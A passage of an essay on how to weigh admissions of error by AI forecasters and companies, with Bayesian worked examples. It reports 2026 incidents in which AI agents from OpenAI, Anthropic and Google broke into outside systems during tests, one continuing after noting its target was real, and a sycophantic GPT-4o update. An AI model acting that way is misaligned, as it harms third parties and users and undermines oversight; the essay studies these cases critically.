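If he is right, a newcomer in 2016 who counted the researchers who favoured technical work would have been counting one person's opinion many times. Benson-Tilsen doesn't think people can stop deferring, but he wants them to say when they are doing it.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has debated AI risk with Yudkowsky for many years, was less forgiving in the comments. He wrote that Yudkowsky had aimed for a technological solution without worrying enough that this would inspire others to build AGI. Yudkowsky had also, he wrote, thought a small team could win the race while making its AI safe, and been too optimistic about solving problems such as decision theory. Dai said these mistakes had seemed obvious at the time and that he had argued against them in writing,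 which readers can check.

Another commenter suggested that the warnings did harm by drawing talented young people into AI. Benson-Tilsen asked who had predicted this in 2006 or 2010. The commenter pointed to an episode in 2010, when attempts to suppress a supposedly dangerous idea made it more exciting, and added that the warnings were a strategic error even if nobody could have foreseen their effect. Benson-Tilsen granted that this would be an error "in a sense". He was judging the decision by what people could have known then rather than, as the commenter did, by how things turned out.

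## Reading AI companies' accounts of their own failures

MIRI risked losing donors when it said its main research programme had failed. An AI company that admits a failure risks losing customers and investors, and may also have to answer to courts and regulators. Its lawyers and press officers therefore tend to have a say in what it admits and when.

These pressures sometimes favour disclosure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that OpenAI apologised to Australia in 2026 for breaching government websites, while it was seeking to locate large data centres there. A company can also describe a failure in a way that advertises its product. When OpenAI (2026) first admitted that its models had attacked another company, it wrote of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security teams to apply for access to such models.

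Legal risk may affect a company's choice of single words. OpenAI wrote in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed government websites in ways they were "not authorised to". Eight days later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Australian lawmakers that the models had done so in ways they were "not directed to". By then, as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported, the government was setting up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether a crime had occurred. The first phrase comes closer to admitting an offence, while the second means only that nobody at OpenAI had asked for the access. The difference may be accidental, but it is a reason to read a company's exact words.

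### Four checks on a disclosure

Outsiders can't see these pressures at work, but with a few dated documents they can usually answer four questions:

- Who disclosed the failure first: the company, a victim, a government or a journalist?
- How long did the company wait after it knew?
- Could anyone outside the company examine the evidence?
- What did the company stop or change?

Readers can practise on several cases from 2026 in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating computers) got into systems that their developers had not meant them to enter. In June, an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines reached non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic found that three of its Claude models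 had entered the systems of three organisations during hacking tests.

Google confirmed a similar case in September, after a press report. The Straits Times gave the case one sentence, reporting that the Gemini model had hacked multiple systems. That isn't enough information to apply the last three checks, so those cells are blank.

| Case | Who disclosed first | Delay after the company knew | Outside examination | What stopped or changed |
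|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July | One day after it made the connection, but eight weeks after staff saw warning signs | Three reviewers for six days, limited to one week of events | Shut down the main model, paused some training, added monitoring |
| OpenAI and Medicare | The prime minister, 24 September; OpenAI had told the agency on 10 September | About 30 days to tell the agency | Government investigation | Earlier notification, real-time monitoring, wider search for breaches |
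| Anthropic | Anthropic, 30 July | Three days to notify those affected, six to tell the public | Review by METR planned | Stopped hacking tests at once, later paused some training |
| Google | A press report, September | | | |

### Who spoke first

Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. Disclosing the attack second therefore reflects worse on OpenAI's monitoring than on its honesty.

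OpenAI voluntarily told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, about the Medicare breach before the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made it public. OpenAI apologised publicly only a few days after his announcement. At the parliamentary hearing in October, Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

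Even that order was partly the government's doing. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. Government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

Anthropic's disclosure is the strongest evidence of honesty, because the company could probably have kept quiet for some time. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything. However, Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the earliest of its incidents dated from April. Google's confirmation is the weakest evidence, since it came only after a press report.

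### How long the company knew

The prime minister complained mainly about the delay. The agent breached the portal on 18 June, US time, and OpenAI emailed Services Australia 84 days later, on 10 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) says that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August. OpenAI's monitoring therefore missed the breach for about 54 days, and OpenAI then decided not to tell the victim for about 30 more. That decision is the part of the delay that bears on whether OpenAI will be candid next time.

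OpenAI explained that it had been validating the facts. Kwon also told the hearing, as quoted in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. They emailed a public inbox meant for security tips. The agency's staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office didn't hear of it until nine days after OpenAI sent it. The government was therefore responsible for some of the delay before the public learned of the breach.

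*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, in The Straits Times, quotes Kwon as saying, "Our response here was not good enough." He said OpenAI had learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information. Kwon clearly admitted a bad decision and said what it was.

Earlier notices will contain more mistakes, though. In the September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By the end of the month, it said the model had retrieved credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics, as IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reported. Both statements came after weeks of investigation. Anyone relying on a company's first account should also check its later ones.

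In the Hugging Face case, it is harder to say when OpenAI "knew". It connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, which is fast. But that August, OpenAI disclosed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had seen agents using the internet and a message board without permission in late May. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident over an outage the agents had caused. The leaders handling it didn't grasp the significance of the message board, and the hacking tests resumed. Less than a week later, the agents attacked Hugging Face.

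OpenAI conceded that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response. US Senator Josh Hawley went further, calling it "reckless" to continue testing after detecting rogue behaviour, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Whether his criticism is fair depends on who at OpenAI understood what, and when. The date a company gives for learning of a problem may be the date someone senior heard about it.

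### Who else could look

OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face incident. Ajeya Cotra and a colleague from METR spent six days on site at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's own report. OpenAI did not pay METR for the work.

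OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). That left out the warning signs in May and the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's own systems. The reviewers also didn't examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident or determine when it learned of the unauthorised behaviour (MeriTalk, *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, 2026). So their report is good evidence about what the agents did in the week of the attack, but it can't show whether OpenAI was reckless.

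Hawley also complained that OpenAI had redacted important details about the main model and that the reviewers couldn't query it. METR stated that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Both could be right, because METR's assurance doesn't cover the noted redactions.

METR itself thinks outsiders should investigate much more. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants them to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. It says a full investigation could take weeks or months. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent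 investigation, and asked for the kind of access that US air-crash investigators get.

Anthropic had less outside scrutiny than OpenAI. It did its review with Irregular, the firm that had supplied the test environments. Irregular was not a neutral party, because the incidents arose from a misunderstanding between the two companies about whether the environments had internet access. Anthropic said on 30 July that it was discussing an independent review with METR, and a month later it was still planning one.

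Anthropic interpreted the incidents favourably, calling them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend). It had told the models that they had no internet access, so they had some reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. But Anthropic also reported that one model, Opus 4.7, carried on after writing in its reasoning that the target was real. Anthropic deserves credit for including a fact that fits its interpretation badly, though an outside reviewer might weigh that fact differently.

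Anthropic also said how many cases it had checked, which most lists of mistakes leave out. It found six runs with unauthorised access among 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had since disclosed a fourth incident.

### What stopped, and what happened next

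OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack delayed its work and cost it money. The company deactivated the main model, paused some training of models meant for release, and moved staff to security and safety work. It now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning during much of its training and testing. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. When OpenAI published these measures on 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. It restarted that run two days later, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

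OpenAI said its current monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. This is weak evidence that the monitoring will catch the next incident, because OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, then tested them on the same incident.

A better test came in late September, when OpenAI's agents got into another system in New South Wales and OpenAI told the state government within 48 hours. OpenAI was evidently following its new practice of notifying people early, but it had not yet managed to keep its agents out of other people's systems.

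OpenAI's account also changed as it searched for older breaches. In an update on 28 July, it described "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed credentials on other services. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. These numbers don't count quite the same thing, but a reader who saw only the July update would have thought the problem much smaller than it was. OpenAI said the search was costing it more than US$500,000 a day, which suggests it wanted to do more than look sorry.

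Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Its own *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says it then paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which is labelled as AI-generated, describes this more broadly as "a temporary halt in AI training".

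### OpenAI's over-agreeable chatbot

One of OpenAI's earlier admissions followed an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users complained that the chatbot had started to flatter them and endorse bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within four days. In May, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained what had gone wrong.

OpenAI said the probable cause was that it had started to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often reward answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the ratings had weakened the part of the training that limited flattery. It also admitted that it was wrong to release the model after some expert testers had said it felt slightly off. It had done so because the model's test scores and a trial with users looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases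 measured sycophancy. OpenAI promised to add such tests, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the scores were good.

Part of this is easy to check. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on a test designed to provoke them. OpenAI wrote and scored the test itself, but this was still better than having no test. Outsiders can't easily tell whether testers' doubts have blocked a release since then, because a company has little reason to announce a model it held back.

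OpenAI's admission also covered only one faulty update to GPT-4o, released in April 2025. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had designed GPT-4o in a way that fostered psychological dependence. OpenAI has denied responsibility. Raine died two weeks before the update, so OpenAI's account of it doesn't answer a complaint about the model as it was before.

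### Anthropic's dropped pledge

A company can also abandon a commitment without calling it a mistake. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it pledged to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

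Anthropic gave several reasons for replacing the pledge. Tests of dangerous capabilities had given ambiguous results, so it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had been slow to regulate. A single company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards. And if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic promised instead to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

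Anthropic admitted that the policy had failed to build the wider agreement about risk that the company had hoped for, but did not say that making the pledge had been an error. It said the policy had pushed its staff to develop safeguards and had encouraged other companies to adopt similar policies. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training while competitors were "blazing ahead", and denied that the change was a U-turn.

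The argument about competitors is the hardest to present as a response to new events, because Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and earlier versions of its policy show that it had considered them. The 2023 version allowed for loosening the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. A 2024 version allowed for weaker safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. By 2026, Anthropic considered ordinary competition a sufficient reason to loosen its restrictions. It hasn't said whether it made a poor forecast in 2023, underestimating how strong that competition would be, or made a promise it should have known it might not keep.

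Chris Painter, METR's policy director, read a draft of the new policy and found the change understandable, but he told TIME it was a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI's capabilities. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

Anthropic paused some of its riskier training that summer, which shows that it will still stop work in some circumstances. But it did so after its models had broken into other organisations' systems, and the 2023 pledge was meant to make it stop before anything went wrong.

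## Testing whether a concession touches the main conclusion

Anthropic admitted in 2026 that its safety policy had failed to build wide agreement about risk, but it still thought the policy had done a lot of good. An admission like this should change a reader's view of the source's main conclusion only to the extent that the conclusion relied on the conceded point.

### How much of the conclusion rests on the premise

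Call the main conclusion C and the conceded premise A. C could be true with or without A, so its probability has two parts:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A) + P(not A) × P(C given not A)

If the source becomes less sure of A and nothing else changes, then:

change in P(C) = change in P(A) × [P(C given A) − P(C given not A)]

The difference in square brackets measures how much C depends on A. A concession matters to C if the product is large, which requires both that the source really changed its mind about A and that A makes a real difference to C.

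Suppose a commentator predicts that AI will cause mass unemployment by 2035, mainly because he expects AI agents to work without supervision soon. After a disappointing year, his confidence about the agents has fallen from 90% to 50%. He thinks mass unemployment is 80% likely if he is right about the agents and 20% likely if he is wrong. His probability for mass unemployment was 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74. It should now be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.50.

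A second commentator makes the same concession about agents, but she thinks mass unemployment is 78% likely even if agents need supervision. Her overall probability falls only from 79.8% to 79%. Only the first commentator would have to rewrite his forecast, even if both published identical admissions.

Sources rarely publish these conditional probabilities, so readers must usually infer them from what the source wrote before the concession. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes two reasons why forecasters expect human-level AI to arrive late. Some expect slow progress on benchmarks, and others distrust benchmarks. If scores jump, only the first group loses a reason for its forecast. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between the timelines of Eli Lifland, of AI 2027, and those of Mechanize, a company that Matthew Barnett founded with Ege Erdil and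 Tamay Besiroglu.

The formula assumes that the two conditional probabilities stay the same, which isn't always reasonable. If the first commentator was wrong about agents because he believed companies' press releases, and he also used press releases to estimate how many jobs agents would replace, he should rethink both.

### Five ways to concede very little

A *peripheral* concession gives up something the conclusion never needed, so the difference in brackets is close to zero. For example, AI 2027 admitted that a graph its team had posted did not show a typical run of its model. The team was right to correct this, but the forecast had never depended on the graph.

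A *conditional* concession ("if I was wrong, I'm happy to say so") doesn't change the probability of A. In an argument with Yudkowsky discussed below, Barnett said he might have misinterpreted some of Yudkowsky's comments and offered to retract or correct anything if Yudkowsky gave specific examples. This is better than most conditional concessions because he said what would turn it into a real one.

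In a *flattering* concession, the source gives up a claim but improves its image or strengthens its message. A company may admit that it underestimated demand for its product, or a person who warns about rapid AI progress may admit that her forecasts were too cautious. Such admissions can be true, but they aren't much evidence that the source would admit an error that damaged its image or weakened its message.

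People also *share out* an error by saying that everyone made it. One reader who reviewed Barnett's side of the argument wrote that "we" had changed our beliefs between about 2007 and 2023. The reader explained that the change was general, and that "we" was also meant to calm people who were being defensive. The motive was kind, but attributing an error to everyone protects the reputations of the people who made it. Anyone who shares out an error should at least say whether other people got the question right, and why they didn't listen to those people.

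Finally, a source may say that it was wrong *only about timing*, as Hinton did about radiologists. This replaces "within five years" with "eventually", which nobody can refute. The concession means more if the source gives a new date.

### Tetlock's catalogue of defences

The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported much the same habits among experts on politics and economics in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. A summary of the book by CXO Advisory, which publishes investment research, names three of the defences: off on timing, close call and bad luck. Tetlock's full list has seven. The last column below gives a condition under which a reader could reasonably accept each defence.

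| Defence | What the expert claims | When it is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions not met | The forecast applied only if something else happened first | The original forecast stated the condition |
| Outside shock | An event beyond the theory's scope interfered | The expert also discounts successes that depended on such events |
| Close call | The predicted event nearly happened | There is evidence of the near miss that doesn't come from the expert's theory |
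| Off on timing | It will still happen | The expert gives a new date, and the old date wasn't the point of the forecast |
| Unpredictability | Nobody could have forecast this | The expert had given a wide range, and now makes less confident forecasts |
| The right mistake | Erring in the other direction would have been worse | The expert said so beforehand |
| Bad luck | An unlikely event happened | The expert had stated a probability, and her other forecasts are well calibrated |

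Tetlock got his evidence by asking experts the same questions before and after the event. Beforehand, they said how confident they were in their own view of the forces at work, and how likely various outcomes were if that view was right and if the main rival view was right. From these numbers he could calculate how much each expert should change their confidence once the outcome was known.

Suppose an expert is 70% sure of her theory. She says that a government is 80% likely to fall if she is right and 20% likely to fall if her rivals are right. If the government survives, her confidence in her theory should drop to (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), or 37%. If she instead says that the government nearly fell and that she is still 65% sure, she has lowered her confidence by only about a sixth of the amount her own estimates imply.

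Experts whose forecasts failed typically changed their views much less than their own probability estimates implied they should. Those whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, changed theirs the least. Experts whose forecasts had failed also found defences such as "it could easily have gone the other way" more convincing than successful forecasters did. This is the most damaging result, because if that defence were a neutral observation about politics, successful forecasters would have made it just as often.

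Tetlock also found that experts were overconfident to begin with. According to CXO Advisory, they generally assigned probabilities as though they were certain to be right. The expert in the example should have put the chance of the government's fall at 62%, allowing for the 30% chance that her rivals were right. An expert who ignored her rivals until she needed an excuse would have said 80%.

A defence can still be honest. When Lifland reviewed his benchmark forecasts, he thought the contest's software might explain one miss but said it could not explain another. An expert who accepts a defence for some of their misses and rejects it for others has probably thought about whether it applies.

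### Six questions about an admission

A reader can put these questions to any admission of error:

1. Does the source quote and date the old claim, or link to it?
2. Does it say outright that the claim was wrong?
3. Does it name a cause?
4. Does one of the source's main conclusions depend on the claim?
5. Did the source change a probability or a plan?
6. Did the admission cost the source anything?

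A reader can usually answer the first three questions from the text of the admission. The fourth requires the formula, and the fifth may require a later document. The sixth requires some knowledge of the source's audience and income.

In its post on large software tasks, Redwood Research named "a key place where I was wrong" and linked to the earlier predictions that contained the error. The author had expected the time horizon on easily verified software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. It now looked about 20 times as long, and more than 100 times was plausible. The author concluded that AI was further along than expected and more useful for AI research, so progress this year would be faster too. The post contains answers to five of the six questions but is less helpful on the sixth, since the author had nothing obvious at stake beyond a reputation for forecasting.

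The table applies the questions to four admissions from earlier sections. The sceptic is Bryan Caplan, who bet that AI would not do well on his economics exams. "Disputed" means two fair-minded judges could answer differently.

| Question | Cotra, 2026 | AI 2027 authors, 2025 | Yudkowsky, 2023 | Caplan, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old claim quoted and dated | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wrong outright | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
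| Cause named | Yes | Disputed | No | Disputed |
| Main conclusion depends on it | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Probability or plan changed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cost to the source | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |

Counting only the clear answers, Cotra gets four out of six, AI 2027 and Caplan get three each, and Yudkowsky gets one. If every disputed answer went the source's way, the first three would each get six and Yudkowsky would get three. The first three sources' ranges overlap too much to rank them by total. Yudkowsky's admission is the least informative of the four on either count, although he may have been just as sincere.

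Every entry in the fourth row is disputed because people disagree about what each source's main conclusion is. Cotra's could be her forecast of METR's time horizons, which she abandoned, or her 10% chance that AI would fully take over AI research by the end of 2026, which she kept. Judges could also disagree about how much the concession hurt her. She had to say in public that a forecast had failed after seven weeks, but people who worry about rapid progress are unlikely to think less of her for finding that progress was even faster than she forecast.

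The AI 2027 team conceded several errors but kept the superexponential curve, the assumption that did most to produce their early dates. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* disagrees with most of the criticisms and says the mistakes did not make the model "bad". A strict judge would therefore call most of the concessions peripheral, though a lenient one would answer that the corrections helped move the dates later, and the dates were what most readers cared about.

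Besides paying its critic $500, the AI Futures Project had to respond to news coverage of its new model. The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the project objected that this and other articles contained substantial errors. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the important things it believed in April 2025 and still believes, separately from what it has changed its mind about. More sources should do this, because it shows readers which conclusions the source thinks still hold after a concession.

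Caplan kept his general rule that new technologies nearly always disappoint. His admission therefore mattered to anyone who had relied on his views about AI, but it gave little reason to think he would judge the next technology differently. He attributed his error to base rates failing him, but didn't explain how he would recognise the next exception. He also hasn't conceded the bet, so the admission has cost him no money so far.

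Yudkowsky's concession may even support his conclusion. In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a reply apparently by him calls the success of deep learning "a huge update against alignment success", because nobody can see how such systems work. On this view, disaster is more likely if deep learning succeeds than if it fails, so the difference in brackets is negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he had been 90% sure deep learning would stall, and thought disaster 80% likely if it stalled and 95% likely if it didn't. If he then became only 10% sure that it would stall, his probability of disaster would rise from about 82% to about 94%.

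Yudkowsky's mistake strengthened his case, which a suspicious reader will find convenient. But by Gwern's account, he was already making this objection to neural networks in 2008, so he didn't invent it after events proved him wrong.

### Barnett's argument about human values

The hardest cases are when people disagree about what the old premise was. In 2023, Barnett started a long dispute of this kind over whether language models had refuted part of MIRI's case that AI is dangerous.

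The dispute goes back to an essay by Yudkowsky called "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes". In its example, you want to save your mother from a burning building, so you ask a genie to get her further from its centre, and the genie throws her out. You also wanted her to be alive and unhurt, but you didn't say so. Yudkowsky argued that people value many things, and that any short instruction leaves most of them out.

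Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, considered what he called the value identification problem, which is to give a computer an explicit function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person does. He thought GPT-4 was well on the way to solving it, because it gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually does what people mean rather than what they literally say. He expected people would soon be able to ask a later model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the function. So he thought MIRI's researchers should probably conclude that alignment was easier than they had believed.

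He also said he didn't think that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand human values, or that GPT-4 cared about them. His claim was that GPT-4 goes beyond understanding our values by stating its judgements openly, where people can use them. An AI that merely understood our values might lie about them or stay silent.

Barnett relied on old texts for the historical part of his argument. Nate Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, and said the first difficulty was that the instruction left out other things Mickey cared about. He also said the critical work was both getting an AI to learn the right objective and making sure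 it pursued that objective. Barnett concluded that MIRI had expected both to be hard, and that its researchers were wrong if they now said only the second had ever worried them.

### The replies from MIRI's side

Yudkowsky answered that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. In his view, giving an AI accurate beliefs is straightforward in theory, but shaping its preferences is hard. The complexity of human values matters because it means much more has to be put into those preferences, and every part of it has to be right. On this view, GPT-4's good answers show only that it can predict human judgements.

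Barnett replied that he hadn't made the claim Yudkowsky was refuting. Another commenter wrote that everybody agreed a superintelligence would understand people, and that the dispute was about what happens before there is one. The commenter added that Yudkowsky had supposedly expected AI to grasp human concepts only after it became superintelligent, or very slightly before, but that it had done so much earlier.

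Rob Bensinger, who also worked at MIRI, had already conceded something close to this. He said that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, and that this was "an update to some of our models of AI". This mistake about timing might affect the main conclusion. If AI masters language many years before it becomes dangerous, rather than only just before, people might have time to use that ability to make it safer.

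The argument then turned to how much language ability helps with alignment. One of MIRI's defenders pointed out that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, and that nobody thinks this would solve much of the alignment problem. Critics called this a bad analogy because a stranger knows less than the AI and thinks more slowly, whereas developers could build a language model into the AI, where it would share the AI's knowledge. Another critic suggested making AI systems reason in written text so that people could read what they were doing. The defender asked whether this idea, even with four others like it, would solve a major part of the problem.

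OpenAI has since adopted a version of that suggestion by automatically monitoring its models' written reasoning. This shows that early language ability has some practical use for safety, but not that the monitoring would work on a system much more capable than its overseers.

### What would follow if Barnett is right

An example with invented numbers helps explain why the two sides can't agree on how much MIRI should concede. Suppose disaster is certain unless developers solve two independent problems: specifying good goals and making the AI adopt them as its own. Suppose also that language models have raised the chance of solving the first from 30% to 90%.

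| Chance of making the AI care | Disaster before | Disaster after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 91% |
| 70% | 79% | 37% |

The premise and the change in its probability are the same in both rows. Someone who has almost no hope of making AI care about human values can accept everything Barnett says about GPT-4 and still expect disaster, while someone more hopeful should feel very relieved. So how much the concession matters depends mainly on how hard it is to make an AI care, which GPT-4's answers about ethics can't settle. Barnett said in his post that he wasn't arguing that GPT-4 cared about human values, and in the comments that he was unsure how hard it would be to make an AI care.

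Barnett has the stronger case on the history. The old texts do present specifying goals as a serious difficulty in itself, and MIRI's researchers could readily have acknowledged that this part now looks easier. Someone who had helped write MIRI's material replied that the broom was only a toy problem, meant to show that nobody could write down a mathematical description of an AI that does one simple job and then stops. That fairly describes what MIRI's mathematicians were working on. But a listener who heard Soares call the broom "pretty realistic" could reasonably have expected real AI to misread instructions.

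Yudkowsky is right that knowing and wanting are different. In 2026, an Anthropic model noted that its target was real, which should have stopped it, but carried on with its attack. This is only modest evidence for the distinction, because the model's instructions were to attack.

Vojta Kovarik, commenting on Barnett's post, thought that current models do care about our preferences, and that the real problem is to make powerful AI care about them robustly, even under much greater pressure. He said he would change his mind if, for example, developers could, without adding separate filters, make language models impossible to "jailbreak" (trick into breaking their rules). If developers do this and he keeps his view, readers will know that his view didn't depend on the test he gave.

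A year later, Barnett reviewed his own post. He began by saying that he hadn't changed his mind about its content. He then said that he had been too careless with his language, that people had misread him in a predictable way, and that replying on MIRI's terms had been a mistake. The concession is peripheral because it leaves his conclusion unchanged, and his opening statement makes that clear.

By 2025, his complaint had grown. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) charges that the case made in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is unfalsifiable. If no observation short of catastrophe could lower someone's probability of catastrophe, then the difference in brackets is zero for every premise that anyone can test. Such a person could concede one premise after another for decades without becoming less worried. It is therefore fair to ask Yudkowsky and Soares what observations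 would make them more hopeful. But Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have an interest in the answer. They write that their critics accuse Mechanize's work of leading to the destruction of the world, so they would benefit if readers stopped taking such warnings seriously.

### When a source is right to keep its conclusion

A source can reasonably keep a conclusion after losing a premise if it has other good reasons for it. Suppose a conclusion rests on two independent arguments, and is 80% likely if either holds and 10% likely if both fail. At first the source is 90% sure of each argument.

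| Confidence in the first argument | Confidence in the second | Probability of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 79% |
| 50% | 90% | 77% |
| 50% | 50% | 63% |

Becoming much less sure of the first argument should lower the source's confidence in its main conclusion by only about three points, so the source is right to stay confident. The same loss of confidence in the second argument should lower it by another 14. A source that treats the second concession as lightly as the first has made a mistake, even if it handled the first perfectly. Readers who follow a source for years should therefore keep a list of its concessions, since several small ones can together remove most of its case.

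The calculation works only if the arguments are independent. Two arguments that both assume a sudden take-off in AI capabilities will both fail if progress is gradual. The timing of the source's remaining reasons also matters. Reasons published before the concession were probably part of the case all along, but if they appeared only afterwards, the source may be finding new justifications for an old plan, as Yudkowsky says he did in 2001.

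## Working out how much an admission should change your trust

A source may be right to keep its conclusion after conceding a premise, but readers still have to decide how much to trust its later claims. The error is a reason to trust the source less, and its willingness to admit the error is a reason to trust it more. Readers who consider only one of these will either penalize honesty or trust a source more every time it admits a mistake.

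### The error and the admission

A reader can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to update her trust in a source. She starts with the odds that the source is trustworthy and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the new observation is if the source is trustworthy than if it isn't.

Suppose every source is either careful or defensive. Careful sources get 30% of their major claims wrong and admit 80% of those errors. Defensive sources get 40% wrong and admit 20% of those errors. A reader who knows nothing about a particular source considers it equally likely to be either kind. These numbers and the later variations on them are invented.

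One of the source's major claims then turns out to be wrong. Careful sources err slightly less often than defensive ones, so the likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, and the chance that this source is careful falls from 50% to 43%. Next, the source admits the error unprompted. Careful sources do this four times as often (0.8/0.2), so the odds become 0.75 × 4, or 3 to 1, and the chance rises to 75%.

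If the source had kept quiet about the error, the second ratio would have been 0.2/0.8, or a quarter. The odds would have been about 0.19 to 1, and the chance that the source was careful would have fallen to 16%. The claim was equally wrong in both cases. The results differ so much because the two kinds of source differ a lot in candour and only a little in accuracy.

Readers can easily give too much credit for a long list of errors. If the source volunteered three errors on three occasions, the reader would multiply the odds by 3 each time and reach 27 to 1, or 96%. If the source instead decided once to be candid and put all three errors in the same post, she should multiply by 0.75 for each error but by 4 only once. The odds come to 1.7 to 1, or 63%, which is lower than for a single admitted error. Most retrospectives are probably between these extremes.

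### Volunteered and forced admissions

Defensive sources are more likely to admit an error when they have little choice. If critics have already exposed the error, perhaps 70% of defensive sources will admit it. The ratio for the admission is then 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, which doesn't quite offset the error, so the chance that the source is careful ends up at 46%, slightly below where it started.

That figure holds only if exposure has no effect on careful sources. If exposure raises their rate of admission from 80% to 95%, a source that admits an error has a 50% chance of being careful, so the reader has learned nothing from the admission. Silence would be very informative, though, because only 5% of careful sources would stay silent, compared with 30% of defensive ones. A silent source would have an 11% chance of being careful.

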